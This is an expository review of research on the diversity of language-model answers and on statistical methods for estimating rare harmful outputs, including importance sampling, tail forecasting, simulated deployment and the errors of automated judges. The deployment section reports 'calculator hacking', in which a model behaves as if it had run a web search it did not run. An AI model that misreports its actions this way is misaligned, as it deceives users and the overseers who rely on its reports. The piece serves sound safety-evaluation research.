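Suppose a model gives three answers to a prompt, in the proportions 70%, 20% and 10%. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the answers are Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne, the spread is a fault because the model is wrong 30% of the time. If the prompt asks for a metaphor about time, the spread can be a merit because someone looking for ideas benefits from seeing several. If the prompt asks whether a city should expand its car-free streets, the right amount of spread may depend on what the residents think. If the residents split 50%, 30% and 20% across the same three answers, the total variation distance between their distribution and the model's is 0.2.

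All three of the model's distributions have an entropy of 1.16 bits, so entropy can't show which of them is good. Someone has to set a target first. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who wanted consistency for some tasks, such as stating facts, and variety for others, such as creative writing. Five of them used models to write artificial data, such as film reviews, and found overly uniform results a serious problem.

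The target also has to specify what should vary. One interviewee noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet could have many plots while the boy was always named Joe and the dog Fido. She wondered whether such stories counted as similar. Another interviewee wanted the wording to vary while the meaning stayed the same.

### Whether models converge on the same ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that language models' answers vary too little, both within one model and across models. In their best-known example, they had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They converted the 1,250 answers to embeddings and plotted them in two dimensions. The plot had two prominent clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

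They also drew 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers to one request was above 0.8, while randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models' answers were often similar too, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

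Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are too weak a baseline. Such a pair might combine a blurb for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt would be more alike than that. A fairer comparison uses answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

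Jiang and colleagues shared the answers of 43 of their models, which let Schaeffer and colleagues measure this. They identified different ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the idea in each answer:

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
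| Same prompt, different ideas (clusters) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | – | 61% |

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers share an idea. But the 61% in the bottom row is two to three times the share for pairs with different ideas, so some repetition is still evident in the fairer comparison.

The size of that remainder is uncertain. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but the chart it comes from seems to show average similarities for whole sets of answers. If so, the bottom row can't be compared directly with the others. In addition, models wrote all the answers, so any style they share would raise the similarity even between answers with different ideas.

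### One dominant metaphor

The claim about two clusters held up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information in an embedding. In their data, the two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variance. They collected 750 new metaphors about time from 15 more recent models and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 18.4% to a sculptor, 16.4% to a pickpocket and 13.6% to a weaver. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Of the original 43 models' answers, 90.2% compared time to a river, 4.5% to a thief and only 3.3% to weaving.

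This corrects the description, but the models still show little variety. One metaphor dominates, and many others appear rarely. The rare ones come mostly from answers that list several options, which five of the 15 models tended to give. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when every metaphor was counted, but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, and 85% of those answers used a river.

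Time was an unusually favourable example for the original argument. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time produced the most similar answers within each model.

Neither study shows whether people's answers would be more varied. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so 80% of the time could be copying a human habit accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts through a crowdsourcing site, but left the submissions out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

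### Asking for more variety

Developers may have to retrain a model that can produce only one or two ideas, but if it can produce others and rarely does, a better prompt might bring them out. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues concluded that the solution had to come from training because answers stayed similar under *min-p sampling*. This method is meant to increase variety by adjusting which tokens the software may draw according to the model's confidence. Another version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and describes sampling methods and training as parts of a broader solution.

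Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p sampling increases variety, so its failure reveals little about other methods. They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on 12 topics and 15 models. One added the word "creative", another told the model to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce, and a third told it that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

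Each rewording raised the measured diversity in 80 to 92% of 108 comparisons. The poet prompt had the largest effect, raising the *effective rank* of the pooled answers from 44 to 120. Effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers' embeddings vary.

More varied embeddings may not mean more ideas, because embeddings also reflect vocabulary and sentence structure. When a language model labelled the idea in each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0 with the poet prompt, which could be chance. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify, but that model failed to classify about 40% of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20% before.

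The experiment shows that a prompt can change the diversity score. It doesn't show that the prompt produces more ideas or that the answers stay as good, because Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality. They also say that the published evidence fails to establish that the hivemind is real, and that they haven't settled the question themselves.

### Counting distinct answers

A count of distinct answers is easier to interpret than an average similarity. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) provides such a count for prompts that have many good answers. The benchmark draws ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, as *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes, then groups them and reports the number of groups. Its prompts, 100 written for the benchmark and 1,000 taken from real conversations, include requests for product recommendations, opinions and the roll of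 an imaginary 20-sided die.

The grouping rule counts two answers as different if someone who has seen one would still benefit from seeing the other. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025), annotators applied this test to 1,100 pairs of answers, and 1,000 of those pairs were used to train a classifier. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the classifier has an AUROC of 0.81 against human labels, so its counts are approximate.

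Suppose ten metaphors about time contain seven rivers, two thieves and one weaver. The count is 3. It would also be 3 for four rivers, three thieves and three weavers, so the count should appear alongside the top share. The count also ignores quality, because ten bad metaphors can all be different. NoveltyBench therefore has a second score, which *String Seed of Thought* (2025) describes as adding up the quality of the new answers while allowing for the user's limited patience. Leaving aside any rescaling, it is

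utility = Σ 0.8^(i−1) × (quality of answer i), summed over the answers that start a new group

If every metaphor has a quality of 1 and new ideas appear at positions 1, 3 and 7, the utility is 1 + 0.64 + 0.26 = 1.90. Ten different metaphors of the same quality would score 4.46.

Zhang and colleagues found that 20 leading models from early 2025 produced much less variety than human writers. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. The metaphor studies lack such a human comparison, although this one covers different prompts and older models. Variety increased when a model generated new answers with its earlier ones in its context. A general instruction to be novel helped only marginally. Schaeffer and colleagues note this result, which agrees with their own count of ideas.

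Even here, the highest possible count of different answers isn't always the target. Ten rolls of a fair 20-sided die produce 8.0 different numbers on average. A model that produced ten different numbers every time would score higher than the die, but it would be avoiding repeats instead of imitating random rolls.

### Showing many answers to people

Scores reduce a set of answers to one number, while reading every answer takes time. Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE as a middle ground. It draws each answer as a left-to-right path through a graph and merges words that match or have similar meanings in context. The paths run together where all the answers use the same phrase, branch where the answers differ, and can join again later. GROVE shows words in larger text when they appear in more answers.

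They tested the graph against a plain list in three online studies, in which people played the part of game designers comparing descriptions of monsters and places:

| Task | People | More accurate | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two sets is more varied | 47 | Graph | 12 points |
| Answering questions about one set | 44 | List | 6 points |
| Finding differences between two sets | 40 | List | 10 points |

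The questions about one set included which name appeared most often, and the comparison task included working out which prompt had produced a given sentence. A list suits such details because people can read each answer in full. The accuracy result is the least reliable because it excludes people who didn't complete a task with both displays, including 18 of the 44 in the second study.

The advantage for judging variety also depends on the answer key. Reif and colleagues generated the two sets at temperatures 0.1 apart and counted the higher-temperature set as more varied, but a higher temperature doesn't always produce more variety. When they asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess, it kept returning Zeus at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and only the phrasing changed.

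GROVE's graph works best for short answers with a similar structure. It becomes too tangled to read when the answers are long stories that soon diverge. Most participants liked the idea of combining the graph with a list. The tool allows this, but the studies didn't test it.

### Matching the spread of human opinion

On contested questions, some researchers want a model's answers to vary as people's answers do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls this *distributional pluralism*, meaning that a model's distribution over answers matches that of a target population. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the condition as

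P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here P_M is the model's probability for answer y to question x, and P_H is the share of people in population g who give that answer. The population could be everyone in a country or only its young women, and each choice sets a different target. The human shares come from a survey, so they have sampling errors of their own.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested how closely four models match people on ten questions about social attitudes in the United States and 16 about values in 63 countries. Each prompt described a survey respondent by details such as age, sex and education. The model had to give either the one answer that this person would choose or a probability for every option. Chen and colleagues then pooled the results and measured their Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers:

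| Survey | Single answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| US attitudes | 0.056 to 0.090 | 0.011 to 0.023 |
| Values in 63 countries | 0.23 to 0.38 | 0.037 to 0.046 |

The bottom right cell leaves out Llama-3.1-8B, which gave unusable output 85% of the time. If people split evenly between two answers to a question, a divergence of 0.011 would mean that the model split about 62% to 38%, and 0.090 would mean about 83% to 17%.

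Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, found the same advantage for stated percentages. They used 84 policy questions and divided Americans into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, which gave 1,680 cases. For each case, they had GPT-4o mini play a member of the group 20 times and, separately, state the group's percentages once. The stated percentages were closer to the survey in 77.3% of the cases. The role-played answers were often identical in all 20 runs, which made them the better match in some cases where nearly everyone in the group agreed.

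Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, compared the two methods on three surveys, using a score where 100 is a perfect match. Averaged over five models, stated percentages scored 80 and repeated answers scored 64. But they drew only five answers per question, which lowers the score for repeated answers. If people split evenly between two options, five answers from a perfectly matched model would score only 81 on average.

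They also trained a simple regression to convert the models' percentages into human ones, for example by shrinking a figure that tends to be too high. After this correction, both methods scored about 85. Between one and ten human distributions could be enough to train the regression. The correction improved the match for some groups and worsened it for others.

### When the averages match but the distribution doesn't

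A model's answers can seem to match a survey well if researchers compare only averages. Suppose half of a group of shoppers buy one pack of noodles and half buy nine. A model that always answers five has the right average but matches no shopper's choice.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme version of this problem. It used an unpublished Korean experiment from 2010, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. In the experiment, 52 people in their twenties chose among three brands of instant noodles under 12 promotions, such as a coupon or a free gift. Ten models simulated the same shoppers.

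The table shows how far the quantities two of the models bought were from the quantities humans bought. Both measures are in packs, and the Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions. The bottom row is a baseline that ignores the promotion and always predicts the pooled distribution of all human purchases.

| | Average error in mean quantity | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
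| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Pooled human answers | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Qwen3-VL-8B came closest of the ten models to the human averages, but three others had more accurate distributions. None came close to the baseline, which is hard to beat because it uses the human answers and the promotions changed people's purchases only modestly. The models did much better at choosing brands, where the best had a divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the pooled answers.

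A model can also match the overall distribution while being wrong about the groups within it. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour a proposal. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% support overall, but its distribution for each group is off by 0.6.

Chen and colleagues found that models treated people's identities as a much better guide to their opinions than those identities really are. In the US survey, people's political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but in the models' answers they explained up to 67%. They also compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among people with similar details. No model predicted individuals' answers better than the table, and on the international questions all of them did much worse than it.

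### Why stated percentages match better

Simulating one survey respondent is a different task from describing many. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 respondents has a 60% chance of choosing A and a 40% chance of choosing B. If it must give one answer per person, its best guess is A every time, so the pooled result is 100% for A. If it gives the probabilities instead, the pooled result is 60% for A and 40% for B. Both results come from the same estimates, but the single answers omit the minority view.

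Random sampling could restore that view if the model chose A in 60% of runs. But post-trained models often fail to choose answers at the intended rates. GPT-4o, for example, failed when asked to answer A 70% of the time.

Reasoning may make the problem worse. When Moon and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, the average divergence from the human answers rose from 0.264 to 0.286, and to 0.290 when the reasoning had to follow a fixed structure. They suggest that a written justification commits the model to one answer. Gong and colleagues required a justification with each role-played answer, which may have contributed to the identical answers in their study.

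The model may also be recalling the percentages it states from published polls. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o mini's training data could include results from the survey they used, because they were published before its training cutoff. Recalling a poll is useful for estimating public opinion, but it doesn't make the model's own answers more varied.

The better match is therefore evidence of how well a model can estimate people's answers, not of how it answers when asked for its view. It does not conflict with the finding by Kirchhof and colleagues that models describe their own answer distributions poorly, because the percentages here describe other people. Wu and Bodhwani warn that stated percentages, sampled answers and token probabilities are different quantities. A developer who wants users to receive a representative range of answers has to test sampled answers.

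### Whether a model should match a population

The case for distributional pluralism is strongest when many answers are used together. Someone testing a questionnaire on simulated respondents, or generating artificial reviews, needs each opinion to appear about as often as it does among real people. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues wanted the distribution to match "the output of actual people" for this sort of reason.

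The case for matching a population's answers is much weaker when one person asks one question. If the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% among three views on car-free streets, a perfectly matched model gives one user in five the least popular view, and that user may never learn that the other two exist. Matching can also reproduce mistakes. If 20% of people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that matches them will give that answer in a fifth of its runs.

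The main alternative is *Overton pluralism*, named after the Overton window, the range of views that a society considers acceptable. Under this approach, the model presents all the reasonable answers, which can be in a single reply. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also describes *steerable pluralism*, in which the model faithfully adopts whichever perspective the user specifies.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a descriptive approach because it copies the opinions people happen to hold. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 argument that alignment should move from distributional to Overton pluralism. This shift seems right for an assistant that advises individuals, because each user sees one reply, not the distribution. It would be a mistake for a survey simulator, because a list of reasonable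 views doesn't show how many people hold each one.

Overton pluralism needs its own measurements. Wu and Bodhwani propose two:

coverage = (supported views that the model gives) / (all supported views)

validity = (supported views that the model gives) / (all views that the model gives)

Suppose people defend three positions on car-free streets, and the model lists four positions, including two of those three. Its coverage is 2/3 and its validity is 1/2. If only coverage were scored, a model could raise its score by listing every view it could invent. Both numbers depend on who decides which positions count as supported, just as a distributional match depends on whose opinions the survey recorded.

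## Estimating how often rare harmful answers occur

If a model gives a harmful answer once in a million runs, a test with a few thousand runs will almost certainly miss it. But a service that handles a million queries a day should expect one such answer per day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 63%

Some days will have two or more harmful answers and others none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is below 100%. At a billion queries a day, there would be about a thousand harmful answers. The probability of an outcome in the rare, extreme part of a distribution is called a *tail probability*.

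The overall rate of harmful answers is an average over prompts:

rate = Σ P(x) × p(x)

The overall rate of harmful answers is the sum of P(x)p(x) over all prompts x, where P(x) is the share of queries that consist of x and p(x) is the chance that an answer to x is harmful. A rate of one in a million could come from a model that always answers one prompt in a million harmfully and never any other, or from a model that answers every prompt harmfully one time in a million. One answer per prompt would expose the first model, but only if the test included the right prompt. The second model could be tested with any prompt, but it would take about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer. Replaying a known incident starts from a prompt that has already produced a harmful answer, so it measures only how rare harmful answers to that prompt are.

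### What three answers can settle

A single answer can misrepresent how a model usually responds to a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 such requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and drew 20 answers to each request from each model, five at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the most common label among all 20 on 92.5% of requests, and the majority of three answers matched on 95.1%. When only the five answers at temperature 1 were used, a single answer matched their most common label on 90.3% of requests and the majority of three matched on 94.8%.

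Three answers are usually enough to identify a model's typical behaviour, because at least two would have to be unusual to change the majority. They are too few to estimate how often a rare answer occurs. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time, the majority of three answers is correctly a refusal 99.3% of the time. But all three are refusals 86% of the time, and that result can't distinguish a compliance rate of 5% from one of 0.001% or zero. It can't rule out a rate of 63% either, since a model with that rate would still refuse all three times in about one set of three out of 20.

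Larsen also calculated how many attempts a user would need, on average, to get full compliance. The median was two, but it covers only the 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model in which at least one of the 20 answers complied. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is an 82% chance that none of 20 answers will comply.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) compared four models that looked similar with three or fewer answers per prompt. With 20 to 100 answers per prompt, their failure rates varied substantially. Temperature may explain part of this, because the smaller test used only temperature 0. Drawing more answers per prompt helps show which prompts fail and how often, but doesn't in itself raise the average failure rate. Three answers to each of many prompts can give an unbiased estimate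 of that average.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests. The requests were direct, with no tricks to get around the models' safety training. A model trained to judge harmfulness scored every answer. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

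| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rose from one request to 56. Some of the increase may come from the higher temperature, but the share also kept rising as Angell and colleagues drew more samples at the same temperature. All five are small open models that don't reason before answering, so the percentages may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

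This measure is coverage applied to harmful answers instead of right ones. It can rank models differently than their average rate of harm does. Suppose model A gives harmful answers 10% of the time on each of ten requests out of 100 and never on the other 90, while model B gives them 0.1% of the time on each of the 100. With one answer per request, A gives one harmful answer on average and B gives 0.1. With 10,000 answers per request, A gives at least one harmful answer on ten requests, and B does on essentially all 100.

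Model A causes more harm if many people each ask once, but Model B causes more if someone can repeat any request thousands of times and pick out the harmful answer. Angell and colleagues found a similar reversal among real models. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request was sampled only a few times, but to more requests when each was sampled 1,000 times.

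### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to 313 requests takes over three million runs per model. *Importance sampling* reduces the number by drawing answers from a second model that is more prone to the behaviour, then reweighting them to estimate the rate for the original model:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(aᵢ) × p(aᵢ) / q(aᵢ)

Here a₁ to a_k are the second model's answers, and h(a) is 1 if answer a is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives answer a with probability p(a), and the second model gives it with probability q(a).

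Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.001 and the second model gives it with probability 0.2. About 20 of 100 answers from the second model will be harmful. Each harmful answer has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, so the estimate is 20 × 0.005 / 100 = 0.001, the correct rate. The standard error is about 20% of the rate. Direct sampling would need about 25,000 answers for the same precision.

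The saving is smaller in practice because different harmful answers have different weights. The method can also miss a kind of harm that the second model rarely produces. Suppose the original model also gives another harmful answer with probability 0.001, but the second model gives it with probability only 0.0001. In 99% of tests with 100 samples, that answer won't appear, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other 1%, a single appearance, with a weight of 10, will push the estimate above 0.1. The estimates are still correct on average, but any one of them is likely to be too low.

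Using importance sampling, Angell and colleagues matched their direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested two models on questions that invite flattery or invented facts, and importance sampling was again at least as accurate as direct sampling for the same number of answers. The comparison is less informative for very rare answers, because at a rate of one in 10,000, their 10,000 direct samples would contain only one harmful answer on average.

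They then used importance sampling to estimate how the probability of a harmful answer changed across 25 ordinary rewordings of each request. Some rewordings changed it by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A low rate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that a request is safe.

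The method requires the probability of each complete answer under both models, which rules it out for outsiders testing most commercial models.

### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

Users of a released model will send prompts that nobody tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of these will be from the worst prompts in a smaller test. They first estimate the probability of the behaviour for each test prompt, even if it never appears in a single run. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, their method assumes that for large n

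−log Q(n) = C × n^(−b)

This relationship is a straight line on suitable axes. Jones and colleagues fit C and b to the ten test prompts with the highest probabilities, then extend the line to larger n.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has a probability of harm above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If each further multiplication by ten also reduces it by a third, the exponent falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then give a harmful answer in about 1.7% of runs, although we would expect no prompt in a test of 1,000 to go much above 0.01%.

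A forecast of the largest probabilities also gives the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n prompts runs once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if every individual probability is small.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, using prompts that sought dangerous information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts.

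Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues looked for a key term in answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5 were correct 75% of the time.

The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, which fails if attackers learn from their attempts or users find new uses for the model. It also assumes that the ten highest test prompts already follow the straight line. A small test cannot confirm this. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most about 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

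### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another approach estimates a small probability from larger ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (September 2026) used it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to study extremely long and repetitive answers, which waste computing power but aren't otherwise harmful. Their study needed only the models' answers, so it could include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models.

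For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they first ran 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest 10% of answers had at least 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those answers, keeping only changes that still gave at least 878 tokens, and found that the longest 10% of the new set reached 1,719. Another round raised the threshold to 8,118. In the last set, about a third of the answers reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was

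0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 runs, in which direct sampling would have found about one such answer.

The estimates depend heavily on what counts as a random prompt. Eshra and colleagues used a small language model to help generate strings of tokens, and switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. They therefore present the estimates as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as the rates that users would see.

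Estimates become less dependable at even lower probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested several methods on tiny models with known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and so estimated the probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily they penalised underestimates, which can hide a real danger, compared with overestimates, which cause false alarms.

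### Simulating a deployment

OpenAI tests new models on real conversations, which avoids having to invent a distribution of prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
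2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use another model to grade the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
4. Treat the share of replies with each misbehaviour as a forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

Each conversation gets one new reply, so the result averages over both prompts and answers. This average is the right quantity for predicting the number of incidents, but it doesn't show whether a few conversations cause most of them.

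Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while OpenAI's standard tests, which use prompts that have caused problems before, predicted it in seven.

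Predicting the rate itself was harder. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which they expect to be able to reduce. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that its predecessor's rates would stay the same. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed a lot, the forecasts had smaller errors than that assumption in 8 of 11 cases.

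Models rarely recognise the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional evaluations. A low rate of misbehaviour in the simulation is therefore less likely to be due to the model noticing that it is being tested.

The simulation can't measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Both accounts therefore recommend combining the simulation with tests designed to find rare failures.

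### When judge errors make up most of the count

Nobody can read millions of answers, so all these methods rely on an automatic judge. If the judge flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, and the true rate of harm is θ, then

flagged rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

For a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, this gives:

| True rate of harm | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are false |
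|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.001% | 0.10% | 99% |

The third row matches an example in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). In the bottom two rows, the true rate differs by a factor of ten but the flagged rate hardly changes.

Real judges can be much worse. The judge in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which grades answers to prompts designed to defeat safety training, flagged 37.9% of safe answers and passed 16.4% of hazardous ones. With those error rates, a model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would appear to give them 38% of the time. The paper warns against reading its rates as precise and uses them to compare systems. But *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that comparisons can also mislead if the judge makes more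 errors on one system's answers than on another's.

Repeated sampling makes false flags a bigger problem when a single flagged answer counts a request as a failure. Suppose a model never gives harmful answers and the judge wrongly flags one answer in 50,000. After 10,000 samples per request, about 18% of requests will have at least one flag, which is the share that Angell and colleagues reported for Olmo-3-7B. Olmo's flagged answers may still have been harmful, but the judge's false-flag rate would have to be below one in 50,000 to rule out that false flags explain the whole 18%. Agreement between importance sampling and direct sampling doesn't rule this out, because both methods used the same judge.

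*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the effect of the judge directly. It collected 100 answers to each of 50 harmful requests and counted the requests with at least one success. The share of such requests was 100%, 80% and 50% with three different automatic judges, and about 42% when people inspected the answers.

Two judges can agree on most answers and still disagree about the rare ones that matter. Larsen had two models label about 35,000 answers, and they gave the same label to 89% of them. But of the 2,915 answers that one judge labelled as full compliance, the other gave that label to only 49%. A single judge can also be inconsistent. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 requests at temperature 0, and for nine of those requests, one judge did not give all five the same label.

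If s and f are known, the true rate can be recovered with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

θ = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

At very low rates, the correction requires an extremely precise value of f. When the true rate is 0.01%, the flagged rate in the table is 0.109%. The correction gives the right answer if f is 0.1%, but zero if f is 0.109%. Telling those two values of f apart would take roughly half a million harmless answers labelled by hand.

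People have far fewer answers to read if they check only the flagged ones. In a million answers with a true rate of 0.01%, the judge would flag about 1,090, and readers would find the 90 that are actually harmful. This removes the false flags but doesn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a customer-facing system and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. A flagged rate of zero from such a judge puts no useful limit on the true rate. To find the missed cases, people have to read unflagged answers too. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge misses four fifths of the harmful answers, they would have to read about 1,250 unflagged answers to find each missed case.
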